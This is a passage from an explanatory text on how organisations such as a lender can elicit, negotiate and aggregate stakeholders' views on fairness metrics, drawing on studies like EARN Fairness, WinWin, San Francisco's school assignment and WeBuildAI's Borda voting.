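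The researchers interviewed four parents and eight social work students, five of whom had experience as social workers. They asked about the group criteria separately for five features: the child's age and gender, the family's race and use of public assistance, and the alleged abuser's gender.

| Criterion | Support across all five features | Support for the child's age | Support for the family's race |
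|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | 66.7% | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Demographic parity | 43.3% | 3 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Unawareness (leaving the feature out) | 41.7% | 2 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

People who objected to leaving age out of the model often pointed out that very young children can't tell anyone what is happening to them. Participants who were concerned about racism disagreed about whether the model should have access to race. Some feared that access would lead the model to reproduce systemic racism, while others thought the model needed it to correct for past discrimination.

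The 12 participants also disagreed about cases. They all gave the same answer for only one of 14 pairs, in which one child faced a more serious allegation. When the children differed only in age, six participants gave priority to the younger child and five wanted equal treatment. The researchers found no clear difference between the social workers and the parents.

The interviews revealed problems that a questionnaire would have missed. When asked whether a fair model should have equal rates, some people thought the question was whether equal rates were enough for fairness, others whether they were necessary for it, and others whether someone should force the model to produce them. Two participants said they didn't want to lower accuracy for any group to achieve equalized odds, but one supported the criterion and the other rejected it. A lender that counted only their votes would have recorded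 a disagreement, even though their views were nearly the same.

Judging cases caused other difficulties. Some participants called a prediction unfair because they thought it was wrong, without comparing it with any other case. Others found it hard to compare families who differed in several ways at once, even though the researchers had left out some of the model's more than 100 features.

The study had only 12 participants, so the percentages are weak evidence of what social workers or parents in general think. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't interview children or parents who had dealt with the county's child welfare system, so the study doesn't include the views of the people with the most direct experience of being investigated.

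### What comparisons of cases leave out

Even someone who understands every question may be unable to express some views by comparing cases. Suppose a participant wants creditworthy applicants in groups A and B to have equal chances of getting a loan. The lender shows her two equally good applicants, one from each group, and asks who should get the only available loan. She would choose the applicant from whichever group the lender has treated less favourably elsewhere, but she isn't told which group that is. If she considers both possibilities equally likely, she has equal reason to choose either applicant, and a program that learns her preferences from her answers will infer that she doesn't care about groups.

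In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) proved that asking more questions of the same kind can't always fix this problem. It affects priorities that depend on the whole pattern of decisions, such as proportionality, egalitarianism and equal treatment. In the most extreme cases, comparisons of individual decisions can't reveal that the priority exists, even to researchers who suspect it does. The lender can avoid the problem by asking people to compare whole models and showing them the gap for each, as in the example with x and y. Flanigan and Si also suggest asking people to state their priorities directly and using the answers to interpret their choices.

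Forced choices can also hide conflicts between the things a person values. When the participant compared x and y, she had 0.80 in favour of x because of its smaller gap and 0.50 in favour of y because of its lower default rate. If she instead compared two models with equal default rates and gaps of 4 and 7 points, she would have 0.30 in favour of the smaller gap and nothing against it. The random utility model gives her a 62% chance of choosing the smaller gap, the same as her chance of choosing x over y, even though only the choice between x and y requires her to sacrifice something she cares about.

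Flanigan and Si total the evidence for each side separately. If both totals are high and nearly equal, the person is torn, and if both are low, the person doesn't mind either way. In their simulations, learning people's preferences took considerably fewer questions when people could report this indecision. A lender could add two buttons, "I can't decide between these" and "I don't mind", and ask people who are torn for their reasons on each side.

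### Giving the same answer twice

Researchers usually ask people for their moral preferences only once. To test whether the answers last, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The larger study analysed answers from 52 people, who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session had 60 comparisons and included the same six pairs twice, with the patients and their features in a different order.

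People gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time for the three easy pairs and 86 to 88% of the time for the three controversial pairs. Only five people never changed an answer. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason for the changes. Their answers also changed more often when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, as the random utility model predicts.

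The researchers then fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on only about 80 to 83% of pairs. Much of this disagreement may come from fitting each model to just 60 answers rather than from people changing their minds. When the researchers ran the same test on simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly, the models still agreed on only about 89% of pairs.

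Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers to repeated questions 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the question. Models fitted to different sessions agreed slightly less as more time passed, but the link was weak.

The averages hid large differences between people. Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median by how consistently they answered repeated questions and by how well models from their different sessions agreed. On both measures, 147 people were stable and 153 were unstable. When models were trained on each person's own choices, error rates were 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. Predictions for this group also got worse over time in three of four tests.

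Some participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Their later answers are the better guide if they had worked out what mattered most to them, but they may instead have become tired and started taking shortcuts, which would make the earlier answers better. Researchers can't tell which happened from the choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons too.

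Neither study shows how stable people's views about loans are, or how much views change over months. The results suggest that a lender can trust one answer to an easy question, but should repeat the question on another day if the choice is close. If the person's answer changes, the lender can ask whether they changed their mind or found the options about equally good.

### San Francisco's school lists

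Even when people have stable preferences, an organisation may not learn enough from them to know what it should do. In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) challenge three assumptions behind preference-based systems: that people have fixed preferences over the available options, that these preferences capture everything relevant about their values and needs, and that combining them shows what is best for the group. They test these assumptions on an algorithm that used families' rankings to assign places in San Francisco's public schools. Families' stated preferences directly affected an important decision, although the algorithm wasn't a machine learning model.

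From 2011, the San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD) let families rank as many of the city's 72 elementary schools as they liked. The algorithm followed these rankings as far as places allowed. Some children had priority, including younger siblings of current pupils and children from areas with the lowest-performing schools, and a lottery broke ties. SFUSD hoped that this would produce diverse classrooms and fairer access to good schools. In 2018, with families dissatisfied and schools still segregated, its board voted to redesign the system. SFUSD acknowledges in its *April 2025 Update* (2025) that the system had increased segregation by income, race and academic performance.

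The parents whom Robertson and Salehi interviewed formed their preferences by spending a lot of time touring schools and searching disorganised websites, and by relying heavily on other parents' opinions. White, well-off parents said that their peers strongly preferred a small group of schools, and earlier research had found that such schools often had more white, well-off pupils. A defender of rankings could reply that people usually form preferences by gathering information, and that this doesn't make the rankings worthless. Better information might help. So might asking families to weight factors such as distance and language programmes instead of ranking schools by reputation, which Robertson and Salehi suggest, though they warn that the choice of factors would also need public discussion.

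Rankings also left out important needs. A parent without a car might rank a nearby school first because no bus went to the one she preferred, but her list would look like a free choice. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted good programmes in low-resource neighbourhoods, so that children wouldn't have to leave their communities for a good education. Parents couldn't express that request by ranking existing schools. One response is to let people influence the options and the rules as well as submit rankings. Families could, for example, say which children should have priority.

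The strongest objection is that satisfying individual preferences may not be best for the group. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would still have been heavily segregated. Market designers, the economists and engineers who develop school assignment algorithms, have an answer. In *School choice in San Francisco*, the economist Alvin Roth (2026) reports on a study by Lo and colleagues, who had worked with the district since 2019. They used past applications to estimate how families choose schools, then simulated the effects of different policies.

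| Policy | Main benefits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choice within zones, with reserved places | Fewer minority pupils concentrated in high-poverty schools, and schools close to home | Less choice |
| Choice across the city, with reserved places and priority by distance | Can reduce segregation further | Less predictable assignments |

No policy was best on every goal. In this approach, the district chooses the goals, and preferences help predict what a policy will do. This answers the objection about the group better than it answers the other two, because past applications also reflect missing bus routes and other parents' opinions.

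Robertson and Salehi still think that collecting and combining preferences can build trust when people have fairly equal power and resources. San Francisco's families didn't have such equality, and neither do a lender's applicants and executives, so the lender shouldn't treat applicants' rankings of the options it offers as everything they have to say.

San Francisco's school board adopted a zone-based student assignment policy in December 2020, according to SFUSD's *Timeline of New Student Assignment Policy*. In October 2026 it voted 5–2 to develop a neighbourhood-based system instead, although parents had given more support to an alternative that kept more choice (Maxwell, 2026, *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice*). Parents were also unhappy with the old system, but they expected to dislike its replacement even more (Boehm, 2026, *S.F. parents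 hate the school enrollment lottery*).

The plan in SFUSD (2026) would guarantee every family a school place near home from the 2028–29 school year, if the board approves the final policy in April 2027. The district also plans to invest in schools in every neighbourhood, starting with the most underserved, which is close to what the advisory council had requested. But assigning children by address can reproduce neighbourhood segregation in schools. In 2014, the district decided not to give local children priority over those from underserved areas, because simulations showed that this would make access to good schools less equal.

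## Reaching agreement by discussion

Even if the lender knows exactly how each person ranks the models, it still has to decide which one to use. It can combine the rankings by a fixed rule, such as a vote, or bring people together to discuss them. Discussion takes longer, but people may find that they misunderstood each other, change their minds, or think of an option that nobody had ranked.

### Offers and reasons

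People in such a meeting may negotiate, deliberate or do both. In a negotiation, they make each other offers. In deliberation, they propose what the group should do, give reasons, and may change their minds. Ihnen Jory (2014), in *Negotiation and Deliberation*, adds that only some offers count as negotiation. If two flatmates both want the last orange and one offers to split it, they are negotiating, because the offer is an attempt to reconcile a conflict of interest. An offer to help a flatmate check in for a flight isn't negotiation, because both flatmates want the same thing.

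The lender's finance director is negotiating when she offers to accept a lower profit if applicants accept smaller first loans, and deliberating when she argues that lending to people who can't repay will harm them. Negotiating requires having something the other side wants, and refused applicants have little to offer a lender. Anyone can deliberate by giving reasons, but the lender can listen and still do what it had planned.

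Offers also work badly when people disagree about values. According to lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, value disputes are often irreconcilable because people can't trade, and many concern the rights of individuals or groups. The dispute between individual and group fairness is often like this. Someone who thinks it's wrong to give two identical applicants different answers because of their sex won't change her mind in return for a lower interest rate.

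Still, people sometimes treat a value as non-negotiable when it isn't. *Value Conflict*, from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, advises negotiators to check. A facilitator could ask her whether she would also object to a second review given only to refused applicants of one sex. If she wouldn't, the group can discuss that option.

### Looking behind positions

The best-known method of negotiation comes from *Getting to Yes*, a 1981 book by Roger Fisher and William Ury, with Bruce Patton as co-author of later editions. They distinguish a position (what someone demands) from an interest (why they want it). In an example from the Program on Negotiation's *Six Guidelines for “Getting to Yes”*, a homeowner who says "I won't allow development" may really be worried about noise or the value of the house. Negotiators who know each other's interests can look for options that benefit both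 sides and use objective standards to choose among them.

In the lending example, an applicants' representative demands demographic parity, meaning equal approval rates for groups A and B. The finance director insists on the Single cut-off model. The facilitator asks each of them why. The representative says the lender would refuse 40% of the people in group B who would repay, but only 15% of those in group A. The finance director worries about defaults. If the lender approved half of each group, at least 300 borrowers in group B would default, and the representative doesn't want that either.

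Neither side needs what it first demanded. The representative's complaint is about the gap among good borrowers, which the Equal chances model closes. Compared with Single cut-off, this model costs the lender £35,000 in profit and adds 25 defaults. The two sides then look for ways to reduce that cost, and the representative suggests using rent records. Suppose a test shows that these records would let the lender approve 14 more good borrowers and avoid eight defaults while keeping the gap at zero. At £1,000 for each repaid loan and £2,000 for each default, this would add £30,000 to profit, leaving the lender only £5,000 worse off than with Single cut-off.

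The two sides can use objective standards to settle the facts each relies on. For example, both might accept an independent test of the rent records more readily than the lender's own estimate. But objective standards can't settle which fairness metric is right, because that is the standard the two sides disagree about.

Each side should also work out its fallback, which is what it gets if the talks fail. Fisher, Ury and Patton called this the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA. If the lender can deploy Single cut-off without anyone's consent, it has a financial reason to sign only if it expects complaints and bad press to cost more than £5,000. The applicants' fallback is to live with Single cut-off and complain. Looking for shared interests can increase what there is to divide, but the side with the better fallback still has more power over how it is divided. Bargaining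 theory tries to calculate that division.

### WinWin

Users, customers and developers of software have similar disputes about what to build. *WinWin Extensions for the Evolutionary Design of Complex Systems* (Boehm, 2000) describes a method for settling them in writing. Each person lists the things they want from the project, called win conditions. If everyone accepts a win condition, it becomes an agreement. If someone objects, the group records the conflict as an issue, lists options for resolving it, and adopts an option when everyone accepts it. The negotiation ends when agreements cover every win condition and no issue remains open.

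The lender could use WinWin for the same dispute. Suppose the rent records won't be available until next year, and the finance director requires a profit of at least £285,000.

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Win condition 1 (applicants) | People who would repay have equal chances of a loan in both groups |
| Win condition 2 (finance director) | The lender earns at least £285,000 |
| Win condition 3 (regulator) | The lender gives written reasons for every refusal |
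| Issue | Equal chances meets the first condition but earns only £280,000 |
| Option A | Use Halfway, which earns £290,000 but leaves a 12-point gap |
| Option B | Use Equal chances with smaller first loans, to reduce the loss on each default |
| Agreement | Option B, if a test shows a profit of at least £285,000. Otherwise the group meets again before launch |

Nobody objects to the third condition, so it becomes an agreement at once. The agreement on Option B states its condition in writing, as Boehm recommends. Otherwise the finance director might later remember agreeing to a firm limit, while the representative might remember a firm promise.

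In a later version, EasyWinWin, people type their ideas anonymously into shared screens, usually producing 100 to 300 in under an hour. They condense these into about a third as many win conditions and rate each one for importance and ease. When ratings differ widely, the moderator asks what reasons someone might have for a high or low rating, and tells people not to reveal their own. Junior staff can then raise a problem without contradicting their manager. Anonymity also helps prevent the Abilene paradox, in which people accept an option they dislike because they wrongly think the person who proposed it wants it.

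Teams at two American universities used WinWin in more than 100 negotiations with real clients. *Software requirements negotiation* (Boehm and Egyed, 1998) found that most win conditions caused no dispute and that the method helped groups focus on the issues that mattered. But *Comparing software system requirements negotiation patterns* (Egyed and Boehm, 1999) found that teams took longer to resolve conflicts and identify options in real projects than in a hypothetical one. WinWin's developers carried out these evaluations themselves, and they worked with a company that sells EasyWinWin. The clients were in a stronger position than refused applicants, because the teams were building the software for them.

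Boehm describes a $100 million defence programme that he managed without the software. Each monthly meeting ended in agreement, but by the next one people had "reinterpreted" what they had agreed, and reaching a shared plan took six months. He also reports that in the first year of the university projects, librarians negotiated their requirements, saw a prototype, and wanted to start over. The lender should therefore show people working models before they negotiate.

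### Eighteen people and eight metrics

Neither method was designed for disputes over fairness metrics. In the EARN Fairness study, Luo and colleagues tested whether people without AI training could agree on a metric. EARN stands for explain, ask, review and negotiate. A researcher first met each person alone to explain the metrics and ask for their preferences. Teams then reviewed the metrics together and negotiated a choice.

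The 18 participants, aged 18 to 47, judged a model trained on the German Credit data. Each was due to attend two one-hour sessions. The protected features were age (under 25 or not), gender and foreign-worker status. Conditional statistical parity compares people who are alike on "legitimate" features, and participants could use job, savings, employment or credit history as these features.

The researchers built software called the Fairness Explainer and Explorer, which had four parts. In the first, users could sort and filter the applicants. The second showed how the model worked and how much weight it gave each feature. The third explained the eight metrics from the lending table in words and charts, and let users click through to individual applicants. When users moved a slider to set a threshold, the metrics that passed turned green and the others red. In the fourth, users could change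 an applicant's recorded credit rating or the model's prediction and see how this affected the group metrics.

Each person chose and ranked three metrics. Seven ranked conditional statistical parity first, six ranked counterfactual fairness first, and five ranked consistency first. Two people tied counterfactual fairness and consistency for first, so they count in both totals. Equal opportunity and equalized odds got one first place each. Nobody ranked demographic parity first, although two people ranked it third.

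Supporters of conditional statistical parity thought that features such as job and savings reflect people's abilities. One participant objected that age can affect both employment and credit history, so comparing people within these categories may not be fair. Those who preferred counterfactual fairness thought that age, gender and worker status shouldn't matter at all. Consistency appealed to people who wanted to compare themselves with similar applicants, but five participants worried about how to measure similarity.

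On average, people would accept a gap of 9.28% between groups and 13.00% between subgroups. For individual fairness, where 100% is perfect, they wanted a score of at least 92.44%. But only two of the 18 people chose the same set of three thresholds, and the group thresholds ranged from 0% to 30%. Some people allowed larger gaps between subgroups because more features were involved. Their standard for subgroups may be just as strict, because the software reported the largest gap between any two subgroups, which tends to grow with the number of subgroups.

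### How three teams agreed

The researchers put people with similar preferences into different teams, so that each team would have disagreements to resolve. They asked for a result that every member approved, then stayed out of the discussion. One person missed the team session, so 17 people negotiated. Each of the three teams agreed on a hybrid rule, which applies several metrics in a stated order or combination.

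| Team | How it decided | What it agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Majority votes, then discussion of a 3–3 split | Conditional statistical parity for subgroups first, then counterfactual fairness as a backup |
| 2 | Presentations and a failed vote, then a compromise | Conditional statistical parity for subgroups first, then counterfactual fairness and consistency as backups |
| 3 | A debate dominated by a few speakers | Counterfactual fairness first, then conditional statistical parity for subgroups |

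Team 1 voted to prioritise subgroups, dropped the least popular metrics and narrowed the choice to counterfactual fairness and conditional statistical parity, with three supporters each. One supporter of counterfactual fairness objected that with group metrics, two people with the same income could get different answers because of their groups. A supporter of conditional statistical parity, who cared more about equality across society, then suggested using that metric for the model and counterfactual fairness to reconsider a decision when someone complained.

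Everyone in Team 1 approved the final rule, including a woman whose three choices had been consistency, the outcome test and equal opportunity. She had also preferred comparing groups to comparing subgroups, so the rule contained nothing she had originally asked for. She may have changed her mind or just gone along with the majority.

In Team 2, everyone presented and defended their top three metrics, and nobody changed their mind. One member suggested voting on a joint top three, but the team would accept only a unanimous result, and the vote failed. The same member, who had earlier objected that age can affect employment and credit history, then proposed conditional statistical parity followed by an individual metric. Five of the six wanted counterfactual fairness as the individual metric. The sixth wanted consistency as well, so the team included both.

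Team 3 started with three people favoring counterfactual fairness and two favoring conditional statistical parity. One person on each side led the argument, and some of the others participated much less. The team eventually accepted that the lender should remove bias first and then consider employment and other qualifications. It also agreed that subgroups should cover at least age and gender. The absent member had ranked conditional statistical parity first, so a full team might have split evenly, as Team 1 did.

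### What the agreements left open

Luo and colleagues conclude that people can reach a consensus without researchers' help, but these teams had less to overcome than a lender and its applicants would. Before they met, 15 of the 18 participants had conditional statistical parity in their top three. All 18 were potential decision subjects, no lender was there to object to the cost, and nobody deployed the result. In the Kiva workshops, Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues worked only with staff, so neither study shows what happens when both sides meet.

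It is also unclear how well the participants understood what they agreed to. Eight of the 18 found the software mentally demanding, and Luo and colleagues report no test of comprehension. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) suggests that future research examine how understanding affects group decisions about fairness.

The teams had to agree on a metric, and their rules don't include a threshold. Before they met, the members of Team 1 had set subgroup thresholds from 2% to 25%. The range was 0% to 30% in Team 2 and 0% to 32% among the five members of Team 3 who attended. In each team, some members would have accepted a 15% gap that others would have considered unfair.

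Luo and colleagues acknowledge that metrics may conflict when developers optimise for them, but they do not report testing whether a useful model could satisfy any of the three hybrid rules. In an invented example of what such a test might find, the lender has 400 applicants with clean credit histories, 200 of them foreign workers. Its model ignores worker status but favours people who have lived at the same address for years, which fewer foreign workers have done.

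| Rule | Foreign workers approved | Others approved | Gap | Decisions that stay the same if worker status changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 90 (45%) | 120 (60%) | 15 points | 100% |
| Lower cut-off for foreign workers | 120 (60%) | 120 (60%) | 0 points | 86.5% |
| The same, after all complaints succeed | 120 (60%) | 144 (72%) | 12 points | 100% |

A lender following Team 1's rule starts with conditional statistical parity, so it might lower the cut-off for foreign workers to close the gap. But 24 of the other applicants now miss out on loans they would have got as foreign workers. If they complain, they win under counterfactual fairness, and this creates a 12-point gap. A lender following Team 3's rule starts with counterfactual fairness and keeps one cut-off. It then finds a 15-point gap, but the rule includes no instructions for dealing with it.

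Some models would satisfy both metrics. If the lender looked only at credit history, it would treat all 400 people alike, but it would have to approve all of them or none, whatever their incomes and debts. The practical question is how much accuracy or profit the lender would lose by meeting both metrics, and the teams had no information about this.

Combining metrics can still be a real solution. Team 1 had a sensible reason to use one metric for choosing a model and another for handling a complaint, since these are different tasks. In Luo and colleagues' later study of 26 people, some participants who worked alone, with nobody to compromise with, also wanted a model to meet two metrics at once or wanted to merge parts of several. But if a group combines metrics without deciding which takes priority when they conflict, it has only postponed the dispute, and a developer will probably settle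 it later.

### Running the meeting

A facilitator has to decide who speaks first. Team 2 began with everyone defending their favourites, and nobody changed their position. One team is weak evidence, but Fisher, Ury and Patton would have expected this result, since people who have stated a position tend to feel bound by it. It is probably better to collect anonymous written reasons and read them out before anyone states a preference. Applicants should then speak before the lender's managers, so that they don't just react to what the managers say is possible.

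The group should choose its decision rule before it knows who will benefit from it. Majority voting can be quick but may override the people with the most at stake. Unanimity protects them but gives everyone a veto, including a lender that is content with what happens if there is no agreement. The group could use majority votes to shorten the list of options and then require everyone's consent to the final agreement.

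A time limit puts more pressure on whoever has the worse fallback. If the lender will deploy Single cut-off unless the group agrees by June, its finance director can wait. The lender could instead agree to keep using its loan officers until the talks end, but this also has a drawback if the officers are less fair than the model. EARN's teams had about an hour each, but Egyed and Boehm's results suggest a real decision will need longer.

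The facilitator should also say in advance what will happen at a deadlock. The group might take these steps in order:

1. Each person describes the opposing view until the people who hold it accept the description. The Consensus Building Institute's *How to Negotiate When Values Are at Stake* recommends this kind of accurate understanding, which doesn't require sympathy, as a goal for disputes that people can't resolve.
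2. Everyone writes their strongest argument and passes it on. The next person adds the strongest reply, and a third tries to bridge the two. Boehm's colleagues use this exercise with groups that have become polarised.
3. Developers build a new model that addresses the objection, or show that they can't.
4. The group votes, or a person it named at the start decides and publishes the reasons.

Luo and colleagues also suggest a points system for permanent deadlocks, with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. In their study, conditional statistical parity would have won with 36 points, ahead of consistency with 23 and counterfactual fairness with 21. They are wary of using a technical fix for a social problem. Here, the points system would have produced a single metric when all three teams wanted a combination.

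A facilitator, whether a person or an AI mediator, should also watch for signs that the discussion is failing.

| Sign | What may be wrong | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Two people do most of the talking | Others have given up | Stop and collect written views |
| Everyone agrees within minutes | People are deferring to someone | Hold an anonymous poll |
| The group adds a metric after every objection | It is avoiding a choice | Ask which metric wins when they conflict |
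| People explain the agreement differently | The wording is vague | Have each person apply it to the same five applicants |
| Participants stop coming | They think nothing will change | Ask them, and show what has changed so far |

### Should the group try to agree at all?

Some political theorists and designers think groups put too much effort into reaching consensus. Many draw on the philosopher Chantal Mouffe's theory of agonistic pluralism. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) explains that, under this theory, politics always involves conflict, and no group can reach a consensus without excluding someone. The aim is for opponents to treat each other as legitimate adversaries instead of enemies. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) adds that facts alone can't settle some disputes, because people disagree about which facts matter. It argues that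 discussion should keep such conflicts visible.

*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) argues that developers can learn from disagreement and should resist pressure for everyone to adopt the same perspective. For example, if someone objects to judging people by their credit history, the lender could learn that it is overlooking good tenants who have never borrowed.

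In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) asked 45 design students to redesign a website for reporting potholes and other local problems. Some students worked through written prompts about conflicts between stakeholders, and others got objections from an AI agent. Both groups reported reconsidering more and made more improvements than students who only reflected on their work. But the objections came from imagined stakeholders, so the study doesn't show whether real opponents would have liked the new designs better.

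The main reply is that a deployed model has to reflect some choice. When the market trader applies for a loan, the lender must say yes or no. If the group won't choose a metric, the developers or the finance director will choose one for it. The lender can let applicants make some choices themselves, such as whether to share their bank transactions, but not how equal approval rates should be, because those rates depend on the decisions about all applicants.

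Even people who warn against consensus often accept that discussion must produce a result. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) describes Recursive Public, a project led by the think tank Chatham House and the Taiwanese civic group vTaiwan. Its organisers worried that too much emphasis on consensus would hide the variety of people's opinions. But vTaiwan's representatives said they used the opinions they collected as a starting point for in-person negotiations.

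Having to choose doesn't justify hiding the disagreement. The experienced public-sector designers Han and Martelaro interviewed advised naming which values a design puts first and which it defers, without claiming to have resolved every conflict. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) propose treating law and safety as fixed limits and letting people's ethical preferences change the system's behaviour within them while it runs. Their example is a drone that balances data quality against privacy and disturbance to wildlife. A lender would have to keep its rules stable for longer, so that applicants know what to expect. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) also treats revision as essential. People can revise a decision more easily if they know who objected to it and why.

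Recording disagreement has drawbacks. A lender may fear that a written objection will help someone sue it, and the losing side may keep trying to reopen the decision. But without a record, an organisation can claim support it never had, as Amsterdam came close to doing with its Participation Council. The lender could attach a page to its agreement listing the chosen model, the metric that takes priority, each objector's reasons in words they approve, and the result that would reconvene the group.

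## Combining preferences by vote or bargaining rule

Some groups can't agree however long they talk, and others face too many decisions to discuss each one. Both can use aggregation, which combines many people's preferences into one decision by a fixed rule. A voting rule uses people's rankings or scores, while a bargaining rule also considers what each party would get if they reached no agreement.

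### Models that vote for their owners

412 Food Rescue is a Pittsburgh non-profit that passes on surplus food from shops and other donors. A dispatcher chooses a recipient organisation, such as a food pantry or shelter, and a volunteer delivers the food. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with the charity on *WeBuildAI*. At the time, each dispatcher could face more than 100 donations on a busy day. Dispatchers tended to pick organisations they had used recently, and 20% of recipients got 70% of the donations.

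The charity wanted software to suggest recipients, but its staff were unsure how to balance need against distance. Always choosing the nearest recipient saves volunteers time, but it sends less food to poor neighbourhoods because donors are often in wealthier areas.

Lee and colleagues spent a year helping the people involved settle this trade-off. Each of 23 participants answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in travel time, size, local poverty and income, access to fresh food, and how much they had recently received. The researchers fitted a random utility model to each person's answers. Fifteen people stayed for the later sessions, where they wrote their own scoring rules and decided whether those rules or the fitted model represented them better. Ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rules.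 The researchers still counted votes from the other eight people's fitted models, although those people had never compared their models with an alternative.

The way the researchers asked about preferences affected the answers. One employee thought about daily operations when she compared organisations, so the model fitted to her comparisons favoured short trips. When she wrote rules, she gave more weight to income and poverty. She chose the fitted model because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice, but the model based on her rules would have produced quite different votes on her behalf.

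When a donation comes in, each person's model ranks all the organisations that could take it. The software uses the Borda count to combine the rankings. In each ranking of m organisations, the one in position k gets m − k points, so the first of 100 gets 99 points and the last gets none. The dispatcher sees the twelve organisations with the most points, along with each stakeholder group's average ranking of them, and makes the final choice.

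Lee and colleagues chose the Borda rule partly because it tolerates mistakes in the predicted rankings. Procaccia (2026) explains informally in *Social Choice and AI* that if the true Borda scores of two options are far enough apart, random errors are unlikely to reverse their order. The result doesn't cover errors that all point the same way. If everyone's model underrated poverty, the combined ranking would underrate it too.

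### Who gets how many votes

The researchers also asked participants how to divide the votes. All but one thought the shares should depend on people's roles. The researchers averaged the proposals and split each group's share equally among its members.

| Group | Participants | Group's share of the vote | Share per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% |
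| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% |

Each employee had about as much influence as five people from recipient organisations. Participants gave staff the most influence because they run the service and know all of it. Even donors gave their own group the smallest or joint-smallest share, since their part ends when the food leaves the building. These reasons are sensible, but knowing how a service runs doesn't determine how far a volunteer should drive to reach a poorer neighbourhood.

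The weights mattered because the staff disagreed with the other groups. The staff's models gave much more importance to travel time and the date of the last donation, while the other groups' models balanced the factors more evenly. One volunteer who noticed this trusted the charity less, though she still considered the algorithm fair because people had built it together. The comparison also corrected the staff's assumption that volunteers cared most about driving time, because the volunteers' models varied widely. One employee suspected that she had mostly heard from the people who complained.

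The people who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually don't know where the food comes from, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at recipient organisations spoke for them instead. Almost all the participants were white, and most of those who answered a question about education had a degree. The decision about whom to invite therefore determined whose preferences could set the weights.

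### The test on past donations

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers'. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all.

| | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
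| Median trip | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |

In a simulation that applied only some of the constraints dispatchers face, the algorithm spread donations more evenly and sent them to poorer areas without longer trips. The simulation didn't isolate the effect of the voting. Any program that considers all 380 eligible organisations might do better than a busy person relying on memory, and the researchers didn't test an algorithm designed by staff alone. Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so it is easy to spread donations evenly but harder to do so while favouring poor areas and keeping trips short.

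Participants said taking part made them trust the algorithm and the charity more. Several called the Borda count democratic. Three also said they struggled to think of an alternative, so their approval doesn't show that they would have preferred this rule to others.

### What came after WeBuildAI

Models that vote on people's behalf have to reflect those people's current preferences. Practitioners interviewed for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) said this was hard because stakeholders' values and the membership of the group both change. Some stakeholders first thought only of resources near them and later considered what was best for everyone, so a model fitted in the first week would keep voting for their earlier view.

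Voting can also combine fairness concerns instead of individual people's preferences. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026) describes work by Aird and colleagues on a peer-to-peer lending platform, in which each software agent represents one fairness concern, such as giving more exposure to loans for a particular demographic group. A voting rule then combines the agents' recommendations. This avoids fitting a model to every person, but someone has to decide which concerns get an agent.

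In *Beyond Predictions*, Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) proposed a general framework and tried it on data from Lending Club, an American lending company. The three parties are a bank, an applicant and a regulator. For each application the system can recommend the full loan, a smaller one or a refusal, and the borrower may repay fully, partly or not at all. Each party has a reward between 0 and 1 for every combination of action and outcome.

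The system predicts how likely each outcome is and calculates each party's expected reward. Suppose an applicant has a 70% chance of repaying in full, a 20% chance of repaying in part and a 10% chance of repaying nothing. If the bank values these outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, its expected reward from lending is (0.7 × 1) + (0.2 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.8. A compromise rule then uses all three parties' expected rewards to recommend an action. Before launch, the user tests several rules on past data, assigns weights to measures such as accuracy, profit and demographic parity, and keeps the rule with the best weighted score.

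In the tests, systems that only predicted outcomes were the most accurate but did worse on demographic parity and recommended a narrower range of actions. Making the parties more selfish increased the conflict between performance and fairness. Better predictions raised the profit of strategies that pursued a single goal but barely changed how the compromise rules compared.

No bank, applicant or regulator took part in the experiment. Vineis and colleagues wrote the rewards themselves and added random noise, so the results show how the rules behave with plausible preferences, but not what real parties would accept. The framework's user also chooses the weights on the measures, and these determine which compromise rule wins, so a lender could give profit 90% of the weight and still truthfully say it had used a multi-stakeholder framework.

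Developers sometimes use a voting rule without knowing it. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), training an AI system on many people's pairwise comparisons resembles a Borda count. A lender that pools everyone's answers and fits one set of weights to them in effect gives more votes to people who answered more questions.

### One choice under five rules

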